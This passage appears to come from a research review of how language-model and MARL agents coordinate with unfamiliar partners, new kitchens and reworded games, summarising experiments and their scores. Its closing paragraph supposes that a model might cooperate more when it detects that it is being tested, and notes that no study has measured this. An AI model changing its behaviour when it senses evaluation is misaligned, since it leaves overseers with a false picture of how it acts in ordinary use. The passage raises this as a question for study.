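Removing the wall is worth 5 points, so signalling is better only if $20p - 10 > 5$, which means $p > 0.75$. With two equally good conventions and no reason to prefer either, $p$ is 0.5 and signalling earns nothing on average. Bob gets half a point for bailing out, so he should guess only if he expects to be right more than 52.5% of the time.

GPT-5.2 removed the wall about three-quarters of the time. It averaged 4.50 points over 100 games with a copy of itself, and nine games failed. Those figures are consistent with Alice removing the wall in 74 games and using the lamp in the other 26, of which Bob guessed 17 correctly and nine incorrectly. If so, his success rate with the lamp was about 65%, too low to justify using it.

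Grok 4.1 Fast lit the lamp whichever animal it saw, so Bob could not use the lamp to identify the animal and could be right only about half the time. The pair averaged −0.75 points.

The models' written reasoning suggests why they signalled anyway. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, acknowledged that neither convention was better and considered the guaranteed 5 points. It then lit the lamp for a cat, reasoning that "on" usually goes with the first option. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that a lit lamp naturally meant a dog and never considered bailing out. Hayler and colleagues found that models were strongly averse to the 5-point charge and tended to describe whatever convention they had chosen as the natural one. The models acted as if $p$ were close to 1.

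A model might fail because it reasons badly about its partner's beliefs or because it doesn't notice that the players have no shared convention. Hayler and colleagues say their experiments can't distinguish between these two causes.

Code agents made the same mistake in a more settled form:

| Author of the program | Same program in both roles | Two programs by this model | Programs by other models |
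|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.0 | 10.0 | −1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.6 | 9.5 | −3.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.0 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −3.3 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2 | −7.5 | 1.2 |

Programs score almost perfectly with themselves but around zero with programs by other models. This overall pattern is clear and closely resembles the results of MARL self-play. The exact scores for two programs by the same model are unreliable because they come from only three pairs per model.

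Many programs used alphabetical order to choose a convention. "Cat" comes before "dog", but the programs disagreed about how to order the lamp's states. Some put "on" before "off", so a lit lamp meant a cat. Others read off and on as 0 and 1, so an unlit lamp meant a cat. Both rules seem sensible, but a program using one guesses wrong every time when its partner uses the other.

### An identical partner and a different wording

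A model that plays with a copy of itself has some reason to signal, because if it always picks the same convention, both copies will use it and earn 10 points. Gemini 3 Pro did this in Cat & Dog. To test whether other models could, Hayler and colleagues added a statement that both players were instances of the same language model.

The results got worse. As Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and instead lit the lamp for both animals. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, removed the wall in about half of cases when they saw a dog, down from over 95%. As Bob, both also guessed more readily. The models evidently relied on a copy following the same convention, but they didn't follow any convention consistently.

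Rewording the game also changed the choice, even though the payoffs stayed the same. When the lamp shone red or blue instead of being on or off, GPT models removed the wall more often and the two smaller models removed it less often. Translating the whole description into German made Qwen3-14B bail out more often. Translation can also reverse an alphabetical convention, since "cat" comes before "dog" in English but *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German. Two programs that follow the same convention could therefore assign the lamp opposite meanings if one reads the rules in English and the other in German.

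### Do better models do better?

In the original wording, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think found the best strategy for playing with a stranger. They removed the wall as Alice and bailed out as Bob when they saw only a lamp. Qwen3-Max-Thinking did much worse than Qwen3-14B, despite having roughly a trillion parameters.

Extra reasoning helped some models and hurt others. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.23 points at low reasoning effort to 0.86 at high effort, because its reasoning more often led to the assumption that the partner would share its convention. Grok 4.1 Fast showed no clear trend given the error margins. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 never removed the wall at low effort but did so 74% of the time at high effort. Grok 4.5's rate rose from 26% to 49%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 11% even at high effort, far below the older GPT-5.2.

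So neither a newer model nor longer reasoning reliably fixes the problem. This may be because a model can use reasoning either to notice that the conventions are interchangeable or to come up with an argument for one of them.

### When words help strangers coordinate

The usual methods for zero-shot coordination ignore names. Other-play, for instance, treats levers with equal payoffs as interchangeable regardless of their names. A language model can use a name to settle on the same choice as its partner, and this sometimes earns points that those methods would miss.

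In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, the first player holds card 1 or 2 and can reveal which by choosing action A or C. Either way of matching actions to cards earns 10 points if the partner understands it, and a safe action earns 8. Programs written by different models averaged 9.5 because they independently matched A with 1 and C with 2. A method that ignores the names of the actions and cards would take the safe action and score 8.

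In Hint-Guess, each player holds cards with two features. One player knows which of the partner's cards is the target and shows a card from its own hand as a hint. In the hardest cases, the helpful hint doesn't resemble the target at all and works by elimination. Text agents from four models gave the hint a person would give in 94% of such cases and won 92% of the games, although each model gave hints in only 12 of them. They also won nearly all the easier cases. Code agents did poorly because they relied on rules about alphabetical order or card position.

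Reasoning from a description can also reveal a solution that trial and error misses. In the trampoline–tiger game, Bob has a lever that releases either a tiger or a trampoline. Alice can see which, and may jump. A jump pays off only if the object is a trampoline and Bob pulls the lever. If Alice never jumps and Bob never pulls, neither can improve the result by changing alone, and MAPPO and QMIX usually get stuck in this pattern. Several language models worked out that Alice would jump only for a trampoline, so Bob should pull the lever when she jumps. They could consider both changes together, whereas the training methods would have had to find both by chance.

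### When words get in the way

Names hinder coordination when they favor one choice and the payoffs favor another. The original Tiny Hanabi has a single best rule, which pairs A with card 2 and C with card 1. This conflicts with alphabetical order, and some programs followed the payoffs while others followed the alphabet. Programs by different models averaged 6.5, compared with 9.5 in the fixed version, which has two best rules.

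In the Semantic Selection Game, one lever has the highest payoff, 1.01, and another has a big red arrow pointing at it. Either would work if both players chose it. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote programs that chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro consistently chose the higher payoff. Hu and colleagues' method would have no difficulty choosing the 1.01 lever, since that lever is unique and the arrow doesn't affect the rewards.

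### A shared instruction

Hayler and colleagues propose the *coordination-friendly definition*, a counterpart to other-play for language models. It is a short set of general principles that independent developers could all put in their prompts. Their hand-written version tells the agent to avoid any action that assumes an arbitrary convention. The agent checks whether another convention would work equally well, and whether two identical players could swap the roles it has assigned.

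This worked well in Cat & Dog. Four text-agent models played in all 16 combinations, five games each. Without the instruction, the combinations averaged about 3.3 points. Examples of good coordination from three other games raised the average to about 4.3, a difference that could be chance. With the written principles, every combination averaged exactly 5. Some of this benefit doesn't require agreement, because an Alice who removes the wall will score 5 with any partner who names the animal in front of him.

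Results in other games were mixed. The table gives average scores for two text agents running the same model.

| Game | Grok 4.1 Fast | Grok with definition | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat & Dog | −0.75 | 5.00 | 4.50 | 5.00 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | 95.8 | 50.0 | 82.7 | 50.0 |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | 7.80 | 7.78 | 7.88 | 7.20 |
| Brittle Bridge | −149.7 | −15.9 | −13.0 | −13.7 |
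| Matrix Game | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.84 |

Ad-Hoc Conventions shows how caution can lower scores. The players face ten rounds of a game like Cat & Dog, so they can form a convention as they go. Suppose Alice picks an arbitrary signal in the first round. If Bob guesses its meaning correctly, they can earn 100 points in all. If he guesses wrong, they lose 10 points, but both now know what the signal meant and can earn 90 over the next nine rounds, for a total of 80. An arbitrary first signal is therefore worth about 90 points on average. The definition forbids that choice, so the agents took the safe 5 points in every round and finished with 50.

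Hayler and colleagues prefer excess caution to reliance on a brittle convention. The definition lowered failure rates in six of nine games for Grok and in five for GPT-5.2. In Ad-Hoc Conventions, it eliminated Grok's 4% failure rate but cut its score by nearly half. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how bad a failure would be. Caution probably matters a good deal when two cars meet at a narrow passage. But it can also cause failures. In Brittle Bridge, where breaking the bridge loses 1,000 points, Grok agents stopped breaking it but more often stood waiting for each other, and their failure rate rose from 14% to 30%. Off-belief learning has a similar weakness in repeated games because it too ignores conventions formed during play.

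The principles had less effect on code agents. In Cat & Dog, they raised the average for programs written by different models from −0.5 to 4.5, but outside that game and the Semantic Selection Game, they did little to close the gap between familiar and unfamiliar partners.

### Learning the instruction

Hayler and colleagues then used a language model to search for better principles. GPT-5.4 proposed changes to a definition, and Grok 4.1 Fast wrote programs for Cat & Dog and Brittle Bridge. A separate critic revised each program to comply with the proposed definition. The search kept a new definition if programs revised under it cooperated better with each other than programs revised under the definition it came from, and if no existing definition did at least as well in both games.

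The winning definition is about a third as long as the hand-written one and less strict than a ban on arbitrary conventions. It tells the agent to choose actions that make sense under several interpretations a partner might plausibly have, and to avoid those that work only if the partner guesses one unstated reason. The winning definition improved Grok's self-play score as a text agent by more than the hand-written one did, even though the search had used only code agents. Programs written by different models also cooperated slightly better, but pairs written by the same model did not when Hayler and colleagues averaged over several models. Neither definition helped text agents in the reduced version of Hanabi, so an instruction that fixes a one-move signalling problem may not be enough for a game with many moves.

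### Partners that can talk

In most of these games, the players can't discuss a convention. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tests agents that can talk freely. Two agents each receive a copy of the same 6-by-6 maze with about half the squares hidden, and the hidden squares differ between the copies. The agents must share what they see and agree on every move. Another language model reads the conversation and extracts their route. The score is the fraction of the shortest route they have covered, so a pair that stops halfway earns 0.5.

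Davidson and colleagues tested 32 models alone and with a copy of themselves. They also gave single agents both half-mazes to keep the comparison fair. Nearly all the models did worse in pairs than alone, and small models distilled from larger ones often had the largest drops. Agents that can talk to each other still need shared conventions. In one game between two copies of Grok-3, one agent gave each square's row first and the other read the column first. Neither noticed the mistake at first because the start and goal coordinates were the same in either order.

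Pairs of different models usually did no better than the stronger model with a copy of itself. The order of speaking also mattered. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when it spoke second. As the first speaker, o3 defined a coordinate system, described its squares and asked for the missing ones. GPT-4.1-mini was less careful when it spoke first, and o3 then partly copied its style and planned only the next few moves.

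This suggested having a strong model write the opening message before a weak one takes over. A single message from o3 greatly improved the results of pairs of weaker models, even though o3 had seen only half the maze and couldn't have solved it. The later o3 joined, the less it helped, because the weaker models had already settled on a poor way of describing the maze.

GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also did worse together than each did with a copy of itself. Flash-Lite gained nothing from the stronger GPT-4.1, but did well with a stronger Gemini model. Pairs of different models were more likely to disagree, although disagreement could be useful. Grok-3-mini stayed close to its own high score with weaker partners because it challenged their mistakes and asked them to check the map again. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but the experiment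 shows that results can depend heavily on whether somebody defines the terms at the start.

### Why earlier tests looked more favourable

These findings seem to contradict Agashe and colleagues, who concluded from their partner-swap experiment that language models are robust to new partners. Similarly, Ramesh and colleagues found that Hanabi teams mixing two language models scored between the teams made up of only one of them. The maze results partly support both studies, since most mixed pairs lost points but their scores did not collapse.

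Part of the difference comes from the games. In Cat & Dog, the whole result can depend on one arbitrary signal. In a maze or a full game of Hanabi, a misunderstanding usually sets the players back but leaves them time to recover, and much of the score depends on skills that don't involve the partner. Hayler and colleagues designed their games to isolate coordination problems, so their failure rates show that the weakness exists but don't measure how often it would matter in real work.

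The earlier tests also gave the agents more in common, such as a shared scaffold or a prompt claiming that the partners had agreed on conventions. Independently built agents wouldn't have that help. Code agents in Cat & Dog also started near the maximum score, so their scores had more room to fall than those of the language models in Hanabi. They fell about as much as the scores of self-play MARL agents do.

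The reduced Hanabi game provides a check because it has many moves and Hayler and colleagues paired different text agents in it. A common failure began when one player wrongly assumed that its partner meant every hinted card to be played. Scores were well below the 7.7 points out of 9 that they cite for a MARL method trained to keep its choices unusually random. For full Hanabi, they cite scores above 24 out of 25 for the best MARL methods designed for new partners. However, those agents share a method, and the mixed-group scores from 2021 show that this can affect results.

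## What happens when the task, or its description, changes?

Agents may face a new task, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, or a familiar one described in new words, such as a negotiation with the same choices and payoffs. MARL agents trained in one kitchen usually fail in another. Prompted LLM agents can at least attempt any task that someone can describe, but a change of wording alone can make them defect instead of cooperate.

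In their survey of the assumptions behind MARL, Hu and colleagues ask evaluators to state what changed, when it changed and how much further learning the test allows. Without these details, readers learn little from a claim that a method "generalises", because an agent that fails at first in a new kitchen may still master it after a little more training.

### Why a trained cook fails in a new kitchen

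*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) begins with a small task in which two agents start on opposite sides of an open grid and earn points for standing on different green squares. Agents trained by self-play on one fixed grid did badly with partners from other training runs, as we would expect if each pair had settled on its own rule, such as "red goes up, blue goes down". Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), which trains an agent with a varied population of partners, did better on that grid but failed when the starting positions and green squares moved.

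Jha and colleagues then trained agents in the five standard Overcooked kitchens, one kitchen per agent, for 3 billion steps each. They tested the agents in 100 new kitchens that a program had generated from the same wall patterns, with the pots, plates and onions moved and the grid sometimes rotated. The rules and the recipe stayed the same. FCP agents and agents trained with E3T both scored zero in all 100 kitchens. E3T is a leading method for training agents to work with unfamiliar partners, and it adds random moves to the partner's play.

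If an agent trains in only one kitchen, the rules "go to the onions" and "go to the third square from the left" always lead to the same place. Either rule earns the full reward, so the network may learn whichever is easier. The rule about squares fails once the onions move. Jha and colleagues describe the failure this way, and *MEAL* (Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which Overcooked agents learned accidental regularities of a fixed layout and then failed after minor changes.

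### Training in many kitchens

If the layout changes in every practice game, a rule about particular squares stops earning reward. Let $S(\pi_p, \pi, m)$ be the score of agent $\pi$ with partner $\pi_p$ in kitchen $m$. Population methods such as FCP vary the partner and keep the kitchen fixed. *Cross-environment cooperation*, the method that Jha and colleagues propose, does the reverse:

$$J_{\text{partners}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_p}\big[S(\pi_p, \pi, m)\big], \qquad J_{\text{kitchens}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{m}\big[S(\pi, \pi, m)\big].$$

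Each agent still practises only with itself, but the generator can produce up to $1.16 \times 10^{17}$ different kitchens. These agents delivered soup in the 100 new kitchens. They also scored higher with unfamiliar partners in the five standard kitchens than agents trained there, although the generator never produced those five. Varied layouts helped with new partners, plausibly because a private convention such as "always walk clockwise" is of little use when many kitchens have no loop to walk around.

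General skill traded off against skill in a particular kitchen. Training an agent for a further 100 million steps in one kitchen raised its scores with new partners there but lowered its scores in the generated kitchens. In games with 80 people in two of the standard kitchens, the agents with varied training outscored FCP but not E3T, which had trained in those kitchens. People nevertheless rated the agents with varied training as less frustrating partners, and these agents bumped into people less often.

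Training on random kitchens may not be the most efficient approach. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) selects among 6,000 generated layouts and reports better results than its baselines in five unseen kitchens, with a partner that imitates human play. However, only the layout varied in both studies, so they don't show that an agent could follow a new recipe or rule.

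### Learning one kitchen after another

Some agents learn tasks in sequence and can't go back to practise the old ones. Tomilin and colleagues built MEAL to study this. An agent trains in one generated kitchen for 100 million steps, which takes about two minutes on the researchers' hardware, then moves to the next. A score of 1 means the team delivers soup as fast as one ideal cook working alone.

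If $s_i^\star$ is the score in kitchen $i$ when training there ends and $s_i(t)$ is the score at a later time, the loss is

$$d_i(t) = \max\left(0, \frac{s_i^\star - s_i(t)}{s_i^\star}\right).$$

A fall from 1.6 to 0.4, for example, is a loss of 0.75. MEAL's forgetting measure averages these losses over time and kitchens, giving more weight to losses that come soon after the agent moves on.

The table gives the average score over all the kitchens at the end of training.

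| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection against forgetting | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| AGEM | 1.17 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Online EWC | 1.61 | 1.34 | 1.13 |
| PackNet | 1.75 | 1.38 | 1.29 |

AGEM keeps some old experience and adjusts updates that conflict with it. Online EWC penalises changes to weights that mattered in earlier kitchens. PackNet reserves part of the network for each kitchen and then freezes that part. Without a method like these, agents lost almost everything they had learned.

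The length of the sequence can change the ranking. An older version of EWC, which keeps adding penalties without weakening old ones, scored 1.60 after ten easy kitchens, about the same as Online EWC's 1.55. After 100 kitchens it scored 0.23, while Online EWC scored 1.45, because the accumulated penalties had severely limited the older version's ability to learn.

These scores measure memory more than the ability to handle an unseen kitchen. The agent always knew which kitchen it was in and had a separate output layer for each one. When Tomilin and colleagues removed the separate layers, scores fell to about a third. Training on earlier kitchens also rarely helped with later ones. Most methods learned a new kitchen more slowly than an agent that started from scratch, and the gap was generally largest in the hard kitchens.

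Changing partners caused similar forgetting. An agent that trained with eight partners in turn, always in the same kitchen, lost much of its skill with the earlier ones unless it had some protection against forgetting. The Hanabi agents of Nekoei and colleagues also lost skill with earlier partners.

### Changed observations and rewards

Tomilin and colleagues also restricted each cook's view to nearby tiles, which lowered scores for all three training algorithms. Most of the loss disappeared when they switched to a convolutional network, which detects local patterns in a grid. These agents had the restricted view from the start of training, so the experiment doesn't measure how an agent trained with a full view performs after losing part of it.

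Changing the reward usually doesn't affect how a trained MARL agent behaves, because its network doesn't receive the reward values as input. If a restaurant doubles the price of one dish, an agent trained to cook there will keep cooking as before until someone retrains it. An LLM agent can respond as soon as the new price appears in its prompt.

During training, even changes to the reward that look harmless can affect what agents learn. The experiments on reward shaping showed that different bonuses for intermediate steps can lead agents to incompatible habits. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged, but it makes MAPPO's bonus for varied choices a tenth as large relative to the rewards, unless the training program rescales them.

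### A Hanabi agent that reads text

Changing the number of players in Hanabi poses a more basic problem, because a network built for two players doesn't fit a five-player game. The usual software encodes the game as a long string of bits, and the agent's network has one output for each possible action. Each additional player changes the arrangement of the bits and adds ten possible hints, one for each of the five colours and five ranks.

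Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues (2025), in *A Generalist Hanabi Agent*, replace both parts with text. Their agent, R3D2, reads a standard description of the tokens, stacks, visible hands and hints. It also reads each possible action as a short phrase, such as "reveal blue 2". A small pretrained language model turns the texts into vectors, and a memory component adds what happened earlier. In the design that R3D2 builds on, the value of an action is

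$$Q(s,a) = f(s)^\top g(a),$$

where $f(s)$ is the vector for the situation and $g(a)$ the vector for the action. R3D2 multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and passes the result through a further network. It can therefore rate any number of actions, including hints to players who didn't exist in its training games. R3D2 is still a MARL agent, because it learns to play from reward in self-play.

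Sudhakar and colleagues formed teams from players trained for different team sizes, and R3D2 agents transferred well. A version trained on all sizes at once, with the same training budget, was competitive at each size. Text observations alone were not enough, since an agent that read the same text but chose from a fixed list of actions transferred less well, especially from games with many actions to games with few. Each mixed team included at least one player trained for that team size, so these scores don't measure how well a team of players trained only for other sizes would do.

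R3D2 also played about as well with partners from other random seeds as with copies of itself, which is unusual for self-play. Sudhakar and colleagues point out that situations that differ only by a swap of colours are almost identical as text. In the same test, the other-play agents' scores dropped more with partners from other seeds, perhaps because some training runs had failed to exploit the colour symmetry.

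### What it means to ignore the description

R3D2 always read the same template. A prompted LLM agent may meet one game in many forms, and ideally its choice would depend only on the game. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, define this formally for two players. Let $u_i(a_1,a_2)$ be player $i$'s payoff when the players choose $a_1$ and $a_2$. A description $f$ is *payoff-equivalent* if there is a one-to-one translation $\ell_i^f$ of each player's action names under which

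$$u_i^f\big(\ell_1^f(a_1), \ell_2^f(a_2)\big) = u_i(a_1,a_2)$$

for every pair of actions. An agent is invariant if it chooses each action with the same probability under all such descriptions, once the names are translated back.

To measure departures, they compare the two action distributions, $p$ and $q$, with their average, $m = (p+q)/2$. With logarithms to base 2, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

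$$D_{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac12 \sum_a p(a)\log_2\frac{p(a)}{m(a)} + \tfrac12 \sum_a q(a)\log_2\frac{q(a)}{m(a)},$$

and the robustness score is $R = 1 - D_{JS}$, taking the two descriptions that differ most. Identical behaviour scores 1 and completely opposite behaviour scores 0.

Their example is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard two-player social dilemma. GPT-4 cooperated in 0 of 300 trials when the story was a business meeting, and in about 296 of 300 when it was a conversation between friends. The average distribution is 49.3% cooperation and 50.7% defection. The two sums come to 0.981 and 0.917, so

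$$R = 1 - \frac{0.981 + 0.917}{2} \approx 0.05.$$

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues' definition of robustness is more useful than their estimate of it. They read the rates off charts that Lorè and Heydari had published instead of running new trials, and their error margins don't include mistakes in reading the charts. The charts cover GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2, models that are long out of date. They also shrank every effect by an arbitrary 30% to be cautious, without which their overall robustness score would be about 0.69 instead of 0.78.

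A high robustness score doesn't always show understanding, since an agent that tosses a coin in every game would get a perfect one. A low score isn't always a fault either. In an assurance game, a friendly story that both players read may be a sensible reason to expect cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the partner does, so GPT-4's own payoff can't explain its shift.

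### Small changes in format and order

Stories about friends and business at least differ in meaning. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested smaller changes in ten-round prisoner's dilemmas between two copies of a model. They wrote the same strategic persona as a plain statement, a fuller description or a table. They also varied the story and how the prompt presented earlier moves. They ran each condition 30 times. The table shows the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points.

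| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona format | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Story | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Record of past moves | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of rounds with the plain persona and 23.0% with the fuller description. A longer description may imply more than a short one even when both are meant to say the same thing, so this change may have altered more than the format. The story mostly had small effects, and only GPT-5.2 responded clearly to the record of past moves.

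Switching from the plain to the fuller persona often had a larger effect when the other player was also a language model. The switch changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by 75 points against a copy of itself, but by an average of 27 points against four fixed programs, such as one that always cooperates. The effect was also larger against another model for Claude and Gemini, but slightly smaller for DeepSeek. In a repeated game, one agent's defection becomes part of the other's next prompt, which can provoke another defection.

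In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) separates changes of form from changes of content more strictly, using 12 fairly small open models and several games. Presenting the same information differently had a clear effect in 8 of 71 comparisons. Changing the content, such as by adding a selfish persona or an instruction to reason step by step, had a clear effect in 56 of 111. A few changes of format still had large effects. Listing the two actions of a prisoner's dilemma in the opposite order reduced cooperation by 58 points in Qwen3-14B and 40 points in Llama-3.1.

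A shared order also helped agents agree. In a naming game, 24 copies of a model met in random pairs and tried to settle on one name from a list of ten. When each agent received the list in its own random order, seven of eight models still reached agreement in every run, but took about 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. The shared list order had served as a cue, much as alphabetical order did for the programs that played Cat & Dog. The models' shared preferences for particular names probably explain much of the agreement that remained without it.

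Some researchers choose formats to reduce these effects. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) gives payoffs as written rules instead of a matrix, based on earlier evidence that this makes models less sensitive to format. This may reduce the sensitivity, but results from one fixed prompt can't show how much the prompt matters.

### Payoff scale and language

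Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number doesn't change which action is best, just as counting in cents instead of dollars doesn't. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, used this fact to test five models in 10,000 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. The prompt described a criminal interrogation with penalties to minimise. At the basic scale, two cooperators received penalties of 2 each and two defectors 6 each, while a lone defector received 0 and its partner 10. The researchers multiplied these penalties by each of ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000, and wrote the prompt in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese or Arabic.

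Each agent also received the line "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish", in the same language as the rest of the prompt. The last two columns of the table show cooperation under the cooperative line minus cooperation under the selfish one, in percentage points.

| Model | Lowest cooperation at any scale | Highest | Persona effect, no penalty above 1 | Persona effect, larger penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
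| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% | −44 | −30 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 68.0% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% | 87.2% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.9% | 49.4% | −91 | −68 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% | 45.2% | −22 | +21 |

Han and colleagues shuffled the scale labels among games to measure how large a gap between the highest and lowest of the ten averages would arise by chance. The real gap was larger for all five models. Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated at ordinary scales. Qwen's cooperation fell slightly as penalties grew. Averaging the five models gave a gap of only 15 points, because cooperation rose in some models where it fell in others.

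With small penalties, every model cooperated more when given a selfish persona. The interrogation story may have contributed, since a "cooperative" suspect confesses, and confessing is defection in the classic version of the game. But that wouldn't explain why Claude and Gemini responded to the persona as expected once the penalties were larger. The small penalties also contain decimal points, so the experiment can't separate the effect of their size from the effect of how they are written.

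Within each model, the effect of scale was about twice as large in some languages as in others, and it was largest in English for four of the five models. Part of this variation may come from the translations. The Arabic and Chinese prompts described penalties but told the agent to maximise its reward, so the comparison is between five different prompts as much as five languages.

Han and colleagues cite experiments in which human cooperation also changed with the size of the stakes, usually modestly. The mathematical result applies to an agent that cares only about the stated penalties, but an interrogation story may give a reader other things to care about.

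### Why wording matters to a language model

A language model learns from texts in which wording carries information. A conversation between friends usually leads to compromise, and a negotiation between companies often doesn't. The model has to infer from the prompt what sort of situation it is in, and the payoffs are only part of that evidence. As a simplified picture, let $x$ be the prompt and $c$ the kind of situation it resembles. The probability of an action is then

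$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_c P(c \mid x)\,P(a \mid c).$$

Suppose a model would cooperate 95% of the time in a friendly exchange and 5% of the time in hard bargaining. If a new story raises the weight on "friendly exchange" from 0.1 to 0.9, cooperation rises from 14% to 86%, even though the payoffs haven't changed.

This explanation fits the effect of a friendly story better than the effect of the order of two actions, which has no obvious social meaning. It remains a hypothesis, because none of these experiments examined the models' internals. It does account for an important difference from MARL agents. A MARL agent never receives a story, so a new one can't mislead it, but it does depend on how its inputs are arranged, such as the order of the bits in its Hanabi input.

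### When the payoffs change and the behaviour does not

An agent should ignore changes that don't matter and respond to those that do. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested how agents respond to changes that matter. In their game, six copies of a model each start with 40 units and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, all six lose their remaining units with probability $p$.

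An equal share of the target is 20 units, which leaves each player with 20. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40 with probability $1-p$. Reaching the target is therefore better for the group on average only if

$$20 > 40(1-p), \quad \text{which means} \quad p > \tfrac12.$$

Four of the five models contributed almost the same amount at every positive risk. Four also contributed at zero risk, when the pool protected nothing. The table shows average contributions per player at zero risk.

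| Model | Original prompt | Neutral wording | Neutral wording, own payoff stated as the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

The original prompt used the term "climate account" for the pool and included the instruction that the group "must" reach the target. Stating a goal made more difference than removing such language, which had little effect. Even with that goal, only GPT-5.6 Luna went from contributing a small amount at low risk (7.7 units) to contributing the equal share at high risk (20.1 units).

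Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna could usually identify which strategy paid more on average. Their answers to separate questions changed correctly as the risk changed, but their contributions in the game stayed about the same. Extreme caution might explain contributing at low risk, but it can't explain contributing when there is no chance of a loss.

Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 were tested in both this experiment and the one on payoff scale. All but Grok contributed nearly the same amount at low and high risk in this experiment, yet their cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma shifted when only the units changed. The games differ, but together the results suggest that these models often follow a familiar pattern, such as contributing a fair share, instead of calculating from the payoffs. The results also show why a test of whether behavior stays the same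 under rewording should be paired with a test of whether it responds to changes that matter. Gemini would look highly robust on the first test because its contributions barely changed under any rewording at positive risk, but they barely changed with the risk either.

### Games the models already know

Textbooks and research papers describe the prisoner's dilemma and its usual results in detail. A language model may therefore recall how people play it instead of working out what to do. A MARL agent that starts from random weights doesn't have this advantage.

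*CHBench* (2025), a benchmark of strategic reasoning, dismisses the concern about memorisation, arguing that a classic game is a class of games and not one instance. That argument rules out memory of exact payoffs, but a model could still recall the usual advice for the class. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that its models were reasoning because they faced new opponents, had distinct styles and wrote explanations that referred to their opponents' behaviour. New opponents are good evidence against simple recall of past games. Distinct styles are weaker evidence, since different training data could also produce them, and a written explanation may not be the cause of a move.

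A better test changes the payoffs so that the remembered answer is wrong. Bin Tareaf did this with the ultimatum game, in which one player offers a share of 100 points and the other accepts or rejects it. Normally, both get nothing if the offer is rejected, and people often reject offers below about a third. In the altered version, the responder receives 40 points for rejecting, so it should reject any offer below 40.

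Only one of the 12 models, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, switched from rejecting to accepting at the right offer. It rejected offers of 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 or more. It was also the only model trained for reasoning, though one model is too little evidence that such training made the difference. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which matches the human habit rather than the new payoffs. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, even 10 points when rejection would have earned 40. Recall explains Qwen3-32B's behaviour well, but Qwen3-8B seems not to have responded to the offers at all.

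*Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) found another sign of recall in games with two actions per player. Showing a model solved examples reduced its success from 34% to 10%, perhaps because it copied their pattern. Models fine-tuned on a new random payoff table at every step did much better. Reordering the actions, or shifting and rescaling the payoffs, changed their answers very little, with errors below 0.06. Like training in many kitchens, this fine-tuning varies details that shouldn't matter so that the agent can't rely on them. It also trains the model on the task, so the result is no longer a purely prompted agent.

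### Models that recognise a test

A language model might also cooperate in response to signs that it is being evaluated. Experiments would then overstate how well it cooperates in ordinary use. No study from 2026 appears to have measured this effect directly in a cooperation game, so its size is unknown.

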